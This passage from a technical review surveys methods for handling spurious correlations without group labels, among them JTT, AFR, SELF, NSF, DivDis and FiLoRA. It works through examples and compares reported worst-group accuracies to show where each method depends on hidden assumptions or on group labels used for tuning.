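where p is the probability that it assigns to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the ordinary logarithmic loss. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on whatever it already finds easy.

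The second network's training loss weights each example by L₁/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ is the loss of the first, biased network on that example and L₂ is the loss of the second. An example with L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.2.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is simpler. It trains a network with ERM for a limited time and lists the training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a new network on data that contain each listed example λ times and every other example once. Across four benchmarks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

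EIIL turns the first model's predictions into environments. According to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), it gives each example a probability of belonging to one of two environments and chooses these probabilities to violate invariance as much as possible. An invariant learning method such as IRM then uses the environments. HRM instead finds environments by clustering, alternating between improving the clusters and learning an invariant predictor from them (*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, 2023).

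Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) applies the idea to last-layer retraining. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and refit its last layer on the other 20%. Example i in this second part has the weight

μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γp̂ⱼ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct label, β(y) is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ controls how much extra weight poorly predicted examples get. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 gets about 34 times the weight of one in the same class with p̂ = 0.9. On Waterbirds, this value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is much more balanced than the original data. AFR also penalizes large changes to the last layer.

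AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. AFR took 6% longer than ERM on average, while JTT took about three times as long.

### The two-process example

None of these papers contains the following calculation, which applies JTT's weighting to the two-process example. A model trained on the pooled data follows X₂ and is wrong in 15% of the examples. X₁ is right in 75% of these mistakes, just as it is in the rest of the data. Counting each mistake λ times therefore leaves the weight of X₁ at 1.10 but lowers the weight of X₂ from 1.73 to 1.73 − ln λ. The table shows the accuracy in a test environment where the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time:

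| λ | Weight of X₁ | Weight of X₂ | Accuracy, first process | Accuracy, second process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% | 85% |
| 5.67 | 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.10 | −1.26 | 90% | 15% |

Upweighting the mistakes makes the classifier follow X₁ instead of X₂ once λ exceeds 1.9. This helps if the first process generated the data and hurts if the second did. When λ exceeds 17, the classifier predicts the opposite of X₂.

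AFR behaves similarly, but γ must be set more precisely. The first model's confidence in the correct label depends on both features. It is 94% when both match the label, 65% when only X₂ does, 35% when only X₁ does, and 6% when neither does. Without the penalty on changes, AFR follows X₁ only if γ is between 2.1 and 3.2. At γ = 2.9 the weight of X₂ is zero, but the weight of X₁ has fallen too, from 1.10 to 0.26, because the first model's loss is also higher where X₁ does not match the label.

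### Is the easy feature always the unwanted one?

Nam and colleagues do not claim to work without prior knowledge. They describe their assumption as a "generic form of human knowledge", namely that networks rely on a spurious feature only when it is easier to learn than the wanted one. To test this, they trained networks on data in which two attributes almost always went together, and then swapped the roles of the attributes. They measured accuracy on images in which the two were unrelated:

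| Attribute to predict | Misleading attribute | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.0 |
| Object | Type of image corruption | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| Type of image corruption | Object | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The bias did serious damage only when the misleading attribute was easier to learn than the intended one. In those cases, the network first fitted the examples that followed the bias, and its loss on the other examples rose before it fell. When the intended attribute was easier, the losses on the two kinds of example were almost the same.

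LfF suits the harmful cases. When 99.5% of the coloured digits followed the bias, LfF raised accuracy on unbiased images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses labels for the misleading attribute, reached 59.7%.

The wanted attribute determines the label in these datasets, so a first model that learns it makes few mistakes, and there is little to upweight. Both features are noisy in the two-process example, so even a model that follows the invariant feature is sometimes wrong, and upweighting its mistakes pushes the second model towards the spurious feature.

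EIIL has failed in this way. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) varied how often the digit's shape disagreed with the label in CMNIST. EIIL generalized better than IRM when shape was wrong more than 20% of the time, but failed when shape was wrong less than 10%. Colour is wrong 15% of the time in the pooled data of the standard dataset, so the result changed near the point where shape becomes the better predictor. EIIL's results on CMNIST and MCOLOR differ for the same reason.

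Recent theory states the assumption more exactly. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, study a simplified network and let α be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Early in training, every example with a misleading spurious feature has a higher expected loss than every other example if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

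where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At α = 0.75, it has to be twice as strong. Pooled data can show that one feature is stronger than another, but they cannot show that the stronger one is spurious.

Dividing the data by the first model's mistakes can fail even if that model is biased as intended. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that the inferred groups must meet. First, the relationship between the label and any predictive combination of spurious features must vary across groups, because an invariant learner would otherwise keep that combination. Second, each label must be equally common in every group. The paper shows that a split into majority and minority examples can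 violate both conditions when there are several spurious features.

### Who chooses the settings?

Researchers often still use group labels to choose the settings of methods that train without them. Liu and colleagues choose the length of the first training run, the factor λ, the learning rate and the strength of regularization by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They call these labels "essential" for tuning JTT and related methods. Qiu and colleagues use such labels to choose γ and the penalty, and to decide when to stop training.

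These choices can supply the information that the pooled data lack. In the two-process example, suppose the validation labels record X₂. Worst-group accuracy on pooled validation data is then 0% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 5.67 and 0% for λ = 20, so tuning selects λ = 5.67. If the labels record X₁ instead, the accuracies are 85%, 0% and 15%, and tuning selects λ = 1, which is ERM. The classifier switches between the two features even though the training data and the first model's mistakes are the same.

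Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, measured how much the choice of settings matters. They tested methods with settings chosen by the lowest accuracy in any class, which needs no group labels, and with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. Besides the usual benchmarks, they used GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, and MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records. Worst-group accuracies are in percent:

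| Method | Dataset | ERM | Chosen without group labels | Chosen with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 86.7 |
| JTT | CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| JTT | CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 69.3 |
| JTT | GRACE | 93.3 | 67.2 | 90.2 |
| AFR | GRACE | 93.3 | 52.7 | 87.6 |
| AFR | MIMIC-IV | 72.1 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

Without group labels, JTT lost most of its advantage on Waterbirds and did worse than ERM on CelebA, CivilComments and GRACE. In the first three rows, the figures in the last column come from the original JTT paper and the others from new runs, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. The GRACE comparison doesn't have this problem, and the drop there is large. Even with group labels, neither method beat ERM on GRACE. ERM already did well in every group there, so the patients it misclassified may have been hard to classify for other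 reasons.

A few group labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best result with five labelled validation examples, while DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than ERM. AFR uses the labels to choose among a few settings, which takes much less data than fitting 2,048 weights, as DFR does. But to label even five examples, someone must already have identified the background as the attribute to record.

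Labels for the wrong attribute, or for only some of the relevant ones, are less useful. When Gourabathina and colleagues used labels for a single identity on CivilComments, such as whether a comment mentions Muslims, AFR's worst-group accuracy over all identities was about 38%, compared with 48% for ERM. They also prove that, for at least one group, leaving it out of the Group DRO objective either gives Group DRO no advantage over ERM or allows a solution that is worse for that group than ERM.

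### Early stopping and class labels

The length of the first training run matters for JTT. If training stops too early, the network misclassifies almost every example, and if it runs too long, the network memorizes the training data and makes no mistakes on it. JTT also assumes that the network relies most on the spurious feature at the start of training. LaBonte and colleagues found the opposite on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as training went on.

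Their alternative, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), compares two versions of the network, one from early in training and one from the end. It selects the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most, asks for class labels for these examples only, and adjusts the last layer on them with balanced classes. Disagreement can reveal the rare groups whichever version relies more on the spurious feature. The table compares this rule with other ways of choosing the examples:

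| Examples for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Highest loss under the final network | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Largest disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

SELF came close to DFR with less than 3% of the held-out class labels. But randomly chosen examples did almost as well on Waterbirds and slightly better on CivilComments, and the difference on CelebA was smaller than the variation between random runs. Choosing examples by disagreement clearly helped only on MultiNLI. Much of SELF's success therefore seems to come from refitting the last layer on a small, class-balanced set of examples.

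SELF needs no group labels for fitting, but LaBonte and colleagues used half of the validation set, with group labels, to choose its settings. The results held up with 1% of those labels, which is six examples on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. When Gourabathina and colleagues tuned SELF without any group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on Waterbirds and 43.6% on CelebA. The two teams used different implementations, but the gap suggests that tuning with a few group labels works much better than tuning with none.

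AFR also gets information from class labels. At γ = 0, its formula only balances the classes, and this alone significantly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because the smallest group belongs to the rarer class.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether a better weighting formula could balance the groups on CelebA. They used the true groups to train a neural network to produce balanced weights from each example's class label and the first model's predictions. The network failed because blond men, the worst group, are too hard to separate from a group 14 times as large that the first model also predicts poorly. Refitting the last layer with weights based on the true groups reached 86%, compared with AFR's 82%. The first model's predictions therefore do not contain all the information that group labels provide.

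### Newer ways to find the groups

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid group labels at every stage, but on Waterbirds they may still benefit from the balanced validation set. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the waterbirds right in the training set but only 50% in the validation set, so class accuracy on the validation set can reveal reliance on the background. CelebA is a better test because its validation set has nearly the same group proportions as its training set.

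#### Clusters in feature space

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, propose Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), which looks at where examples lie among the network's features. In their model, the core feature equals +1 or −1 and the spurious feature equals +B or −B, and the two agree with probability ρ. An example with a misleading spurious feature lies closer to the average of the wrong class if

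(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

This has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's condition, with B² as the relative strength of the spurious feature. For ρ = 0.95, B must exceed 1.05.

NSF uses this distance to divide each class into two parts. It averages the two parts with equal weight, which cancels the spurious feature, and rescales the network's features to bring every example closer to that average. It then trains a new classifier on examples from both parts.

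NSF's worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. The paper lists NSF as using no group labels for training or validation, but it lists JTT and AFR the same way, and both need group labels for tuning. NSF also learns its rescaling from validation data, which on Waterbirds are balanced by background. LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% on Waterbirds by refitting the last layer on such data with balanced classes. If NSF also takes its class averages from these validation data, ρ is 0.5 and the condition above cannot hold, so the theorem would not explain the Waterbirds result.

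The CelebA result is stronger evidence, since class-balanced refitting reached only 73.7% there. Li and colleagues also reversed the task, with gender as the label and hair colour as the spurious attribute. ERM reached 90.6% on the worst group, and NSF raised this to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points. Their assumption did little harm here, but they acknowledge that the method may not work when the bias is weak.

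#### A tree of easy and hard examples

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the division into the classifier. Within each class, its neural classification tree (NCT) sends the training examples it classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch. It then trains a separate output for each branch and can repeat the division. For a new image, the branch with the highest score determines the class.

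The paper calculates how many of the first round's mistakes belong to minority groups. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious attribute matches the label, and suppose the model's prediction matches that attribute except in a share ε of cases. The minority share among the mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although minority examples make up only 5% of the data. The formula holds for whatever attribute the model has learned to follow. These methods assume that attribute is spurious. If the model follows the wanted feature instead, the "minority" consists of examples in which the wanted feature disagrees with the label.

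On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. NCT's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM. Garg and colleagues chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy across the groups the tree had inferred, so they needed no group labels for tuning. On a version of MNIST in which the digit 8 was rare, NCT did no better than ERM, scoring 93.7% to ERM's 93.9%. They warn that the method fails to isolate minority groups whose features are easy to learn, and that its inferred groups may not match the true ones well.

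#### Corrections limited to a few directions

Gourabathina and colleagues designed MARLA for cases where the relevant groups aren't known in advance. Like AFR, it gives more weight to held-out examples for which the first model assigns the correct label a low probability. It then lets the last layer change only along the directions in which the features of these weighted examples vary most, so it has far fewer parameters to fit than AFR.

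With settings chosen by the lowest class accuracy, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA and 78.2% on MIMIC-IV, where ERM reached 72.1%. On GRACE, it reached 94.2% against 93.3% for ERM, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A version that could change the whole last layer reached 82.0% on Waterbirds, so restricting what MARLA can change seems to make it less dependent on careful tuning. The researchers note that a low probability for the correct label can also result from a wrong label or poor calibration, in which case MARLA would correct the wrong thing.

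#### Blurring the image

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority examples after the network has fitted the whole training set, when losses no longer separate the groups. He reasons that the network classifies most images by a shared rule and memorizes the exceptions, so its predictions for them are fragile. He blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes.

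On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. It flagged 462 images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group. Kumar divided each class into flagged and unflagged images, sampled the four resulting sets equally often, and trained a new network. Test accuracies are in percent:

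| Data sampling | Overall | Worst group | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (ERM) | 85.8 | 57.3 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
| Flagged and unflagged images | 88.9 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| True groups | 92.3 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 85.8 |

The background still matches the bird in about 78% of the resampled training data, down from 95%, by the paper's counts. This partial balance closed more than 80% of the gap in worst-group accuracy. The sampling also balances the classes, but that probably explains little of the gain, since LaBonte and colleagues found that class balancing changed a whole network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 72.4% to 72.6%.

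The experiment covers one dataset and one random seed. Kumar chose a blur about a tenth as wide as the image and did not test other sizes. This blur removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes, so it suits a spurious feature such as a background. It might not work for a spurious feature that consists of fine detail, such as a small watermark.

### Where the information enters

The table lists the main methods, with class-balanced refitting for comparison. TIVA is absent because it does not rely on a first model's mistakes.

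| Method | Stated requirement | What else it uses | Stage | When this fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | Training pairs | Assumption that the unwanted feature is easier to learn | Training the biased network | The wanted feature is easier but noisy |
| JTT | Training pairs and a small validation set with group labels | Assumption that early mistakes mark minority groups | First training run | Reliance on the spurious feature grows during training |
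| EIIL | Training pairs | First model that follows the spurious feature | Inferring environments | The first model follows the invariant feature |
| HRM | Training pairs | Assumption that the spurious link differs between clusters | Clustering | The spurious link is the same in all clusters |
| AFR | No group labels for fitting | Class proportions; group labels for validation | Weighting; tuning and early stopping | Losses do not separate the groups, or the labels omit a relevant attribute |
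| Class-balanced refitting | Held-out class labels | On Waterbirds, held-out data balanced by background | Refitting | Classes are already balanced and groups are not |
| SELF | A few held-out class labels | Group labels for validation | Tuning | Nobody has named the relevant attribute |
| NSF | Training pairs | Strong spurious feature; validation data | Dividing classes; rescaling features | The spurious feature is weak |
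| NCT | Training pairs | Assumption that minority examples are hard | Dividing examples; tuning | Minority examples are easy, or the inferred groups are wrong |
| MARLA | Held-out pairs from the training data | Class accuracy on validation data | Tuning | Low confidence has other causes, such as wrong labels |
| Blurring | Training pairs and a trained network | A blur suited to the spurious feature | Finding minority examples | The spurious feature consists of fine detail |

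## What can be done without separating the features during training?

DFR, JTT and related methods are meant to produce a single classifier that ignores the spurious feature, so a person must identify that feature, or an assumption must determine it, before training ends. A developer can avoid this choice by letting the classifier use many spurious features, so that no single one has much influence, or postpone it by training several classifiers that rely on different features and choosing among them later.

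### Keeping many spurious features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that using more spurious features can make a classifier more reliable. (Lin and Tan had also worked on ZIN.) In their example, the training images show black dogs on floors, dotted cows on grass and brown camels on sand. One model has learned to use the animal's shape and the background, and another its shape and fur. Both then receive a picture of a brown dog on grass. The table shows the score that each model gives to each class:

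| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right because the shape adds to the dog's score in both, while the background and the fur add to the scores of different wrong classes.

If the dog had dotted fur, both models would give the scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Their average would be the same, so it would also classify the dog as a cow. With only two classes, two wrong models always make the same mistake, so averaging their scores can't correct it. Averaging can still help in a two-class task such as Waterbirds, but only on images that at least one of the models classifies correctly.

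In Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, every spurious feature matches the label perfectly in training. In new data, each one independently has probability p of indicating a class chosen at random, which may be the right one, and otherwise still matches the label. Suppose there are three classes, p is 0.9, and two models have each learned two invariant and three spurious features, with no features in common. Each spurious feature then indicates the right class 40% of the time and each wrong class 30% of the time.

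A single model fails if all three of its spurious features indicate the same wrong class, because they outweigh the two invariant features. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, there is a tie, which the model gets wrong half the time. Its total error is 5 × 0.3³, or 13.5%. The average of the two models has four invariant features and six spurious ones, and its error is only 2.7%. Simulations in the paper agree, with accuracies of 86.6% and 97.4%. (The paper's formula for this example, 1 − p³/9, gives 91.9% for a single model, apparently because it miscounts the ties.)

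These figures depend on the spurious features failing independently. Suppose instead that one change of conditions affects all six, so that they always indicate the same class. They then indicate a wrong class 60% of the time, and they outweigh the invariant features by three to two in each model and by six to four in the average. Accuracy is therefore 40% with or without averaging. Averaging also can't help in the two-process example, because there is only one spurious feature and ERM always finds the same weights given unlimited data.

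### Tests with coloured patches

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, in which each handwritten digit comes with 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch identifies the digit. In the test set, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p. In a control version, all 32 patches have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. Test accuracies are in percent:

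| p | 32 features, one network | 32 features, average of 2 | 32 features, average of 16 | One feature, one network | One feature, average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 86.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 64.9 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| 0.9 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Networks with different random starting weights relied on different patches, so averaging them brought more patches into use. In the control, all the networks relied on the same colour, and averaging even 16 of them did no better than using one.

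The control also shows how little these networks used the digit's shape. Their accuracy is almost exactly what they would get from colour alone, which with ten colours is 1 − 0.9p, or 37%, 28% and 19% for the three values of p. The networks trained with 32 features may have ignored the shape too. If so, the gain came from combining many unreliable clues, which works here because each patch has the right colour more often than any particular wrong one (19% against 9% at p = 0.9). If most patches indicated the same wrong digit, adding more of them would make the mistake more likely.

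### Tests on ImageNet variants

For natural images, Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, an existing method that averages the weights of two networks instead of their scores. The two networks are CLIP, which was pretrained on images and their captions, and a version of CLIP trained further on ImageNet. They tested all three networks on five variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and photographs of objects in unusual poses. Mean accuracy was 58.1% for CLIP, 53.8% for the version trained further and 63.0% for the averaged network. The averaged network correctly classified many images that both of the others got wrong, as in the example of the dog.

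Lin and colleagues also found that the retrained network was overconfident. On one variant, it was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was over 70%. An overconfident model can dominate the average. If the first model in the dog example tripled its scores, the averages would be 0.8 for dog, 0.9 for cow and 0.3 for camel, so the average would again wrongly favor cow.

Their own method, BANG, uses softened labels and blended images to keep the retrained network from becoming overconfident, then averages the weights as before. It reached 64.9%, 1.9 points more than WiSE-FT, mainly because it balances the two networks' confidence. Averaging alone had already raised accuracy 4.9 points above that of the better network.

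Higher mean accuracy does not show that accuracy improves on every kind of image. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that the common correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data often comes from mixing different kinds of test images, and that it breaks down in some coherent subsets of them. Worst-group accuracy can reveal such failures only if someone has defined the right groups.

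### Training several classifiers and choosing later

Averaging ordinary networks does little when they all rely on the same spurious feature. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained two such networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. Together, the networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Choosing the better one using some labelled test images gave 36.0%, because neither relied mainly on the bird.

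Their method, DivDis, makes the classifiers differ. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds both fit these data perfectly. DivDis tries to learn both, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert can show which one to keep.

The classifiers are separate last layers, or heads, on one shared feature extractor. Besides labelled training data, DivDis needs unlabelled data from the target, the conditions in which the classifier will work. It minimizes

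Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms:

- L(fᵢ) is the ordinary loss on the labelled training data. It makes every head fit them.
- I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data. It is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's.
- D(fᵢ) measures how far the class proportions in a head's target predictions are from the expected ones. It stops a head from giving every target image the same label.

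For example, suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows and camels, with half of each on grass and half on sand. If both heads follow the background, their predictions always agree, and the mutual information between them is ln 2, or 0.69. If one head follows the animal and the other the background, the mutual information is zero. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because one head could predict the opposite of the other on all the target data and still rely on the same feature.

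### How many labels does the choice take?

Once the heads are trained, DivDis finds the target images on which their predictions differ most, a person labels those images, and DivDis keeps the head with the most correct answers. The person can instead label random target images in advance, but this takes more labels. The person can also choose a head without any target labels, by looking at maps of the image regions that each head uses and picking the head that responds to the right object.

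Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels in most experiments, but one label was enough for images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. On the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. On fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, it did better with four target labels than DFR did with 128. DivDis used the labels only to choose between two heads, but it also had the advantage of learning from the unlabelled target images.

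The two-process example shows why the labels should come from the target. Suppose one head follows X₁ and the other X₂, and the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time in the target. When the heads disagree on a target example, the invariant head is right 96% of the time under the first process and 98% under the second, so one such label is nearly always enough to identify it. When they disagree on an example from the training pool, the label matches X₂ 65% of the time under both processes.

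DivDis might not find these two heads. Both features are noisy, so a classifier that combines them fits the training data better than one that uses either alone. Lee and colleagues note that the heads will not differ if only one classifier can achieve a low training loss.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

DivDis also needs the link between the two features to be broken in the target data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) varied the strength of this link. DivDis worked best when the spurious feature matched the label in half of the target images. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement directly, worked best when the spurious feature never matched the label. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points in other settings. If the two features are still perfectly linked in the target data, neither method can do better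 than chance.

This may explain the weaker results on the standard version of CelebA, where the validation images have nearly the same group proportions as the training images. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% there, compared with 81.1% for JTT tuned with group labels. On the standard Waterbirds, whose validation set is balanced by background, DivDis reached 85.6% and JTT reached 86.7%.

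Even with suitable target data, the heads can differ without any of them being useful. Suppose the target data consists of two pictures of waterbirds. Three heads could label them "land, land", "land, water" and "water, land". No two heads agree on more than one picture, yet none gets both right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for any number n of target examples, 2n − 1 classifiers can differ this much without any of them being right more than half the time.

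DivDis therefore needs a network whose inductive biases favour useful features. On the fully correlated Waterbirds, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points. Training five heads instead of two did not make up the difference, even though Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always choose the best head.

Later work uses other methods to make the classifiers differ. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also study complete correlations, and train classifiers to disagree on only some of the unlabelled inputs. Scimeca (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, replaces collected target images with images from a generator. At certain stages of training, the generator can combine features in new ways even if they always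 occurred together in its training data. The resulting classifiers were about as diverse as those trained with collected images. Using generated images removes the need to collect target data, but these images have no labels showing which combination of features a user wants.

### Choosing features by instruction

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, let the user make the choice each time the model runs. A user might tell a model that predicts a film's genre from its poster and plot to ignore the poster's visual style. FiLoRA builds on LoRA, a method that freezes a pretrained network and adds a small trainable correction to its weight matrices. FiLoRA adds a separate correction for each category of evidence, such as meaning, visual appearance, sound or background:

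W′ = W + Σ_g a_g(instruction) ΔW_g

Here W is a frozen weight matrix and ΔW_g is the correction for category g. A small network computes the gate a_g, a number between 0 and 1, from the instruction alone.

The instruction has an effect only because the researchers trained the model to respond to it. They sorted the evidence into categories and decided which were core and which were spurious. They trained the model with true labels when the instruction emphasized core evidence, and with substitute labels when it emphasized spurious evidence. For films, another model produced the substitute labels by predicting the genre from the poster's colours, lettering and layout. These predictions matched the true genre 68% of the time. An optional term in the training loss also pushes each gate in a direction the researchers chose.

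Chung and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how strongly a small change in each gate altered the model's prediction. Core gates had 2.6 times as much influence as spurious ones when the instruction was to focus on core evidence, 1.1 times under a neutral instruction, and 0.45 times when the instruction was to ignore core evidence. The instructions had much less effect when the researchers assigned the corrections to groups at random.

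These figures show that the instructions change how the corrections influence predictions, but not that the model stops using a feature, because the gates leave the frozen weights unchanged and those weights may already rely on the background. More direct evidence comes from tests that removed spurious features from the input, in which FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of ordinary LoRA or of a model given only a written prompt.

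Chung and colleagues also ranked kinds of features by how strongly they were associated with the label. Several of the top 20 were mostly spurious, so the ranking could not replace the researchers' own judgement, as the impossibility theorem would suggest.

### When does the deciding information arrive?

These approaches differ from last-layer retraining mainly in who provides the missing information and when:

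| Approach | What decides which features matter | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | A reweighting set balanced on a named attribute | Someone who knows which attribute is spurious | After feature training, before the last layer is refitted |
| Averaging diverse models | The assumption that spurious features fail in different directions | The developer | Before the models go into use |
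| DivDis | Unlabelled target images, then labels for a few of them | Someone with access to the target | Images during training, labels afterwards |
| FiLoRA | Categories of evidence and substitute labels, then an instruction | The researchers, then the user | Before and during training, then at each use |

DivDis needs different knowledge from DFR. A person labeling target examples for DivDis only has to recognize that a cow in the desert is a cow, while a person building DFR's balanced reweighting set has to know that the background is a problem. Target labels can also correct a mistaken belief about which feature is spurious, which a balanced set can't do.

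With FiLoRA, a user can easily reverse a wrong choice by changing the instruction. But the user can control only the categories that the researchers defined. If no category covers watermarks, for example, the model has no gate trained to suppress them.

DivDis can only select from the heads it has trained, so more labels will not help if none of those heads uses the core feature. A developer with four target labels may have no better option than DivDis, but one with several hundred could also refit the last layer and compare the two methods on held-out labelled images.
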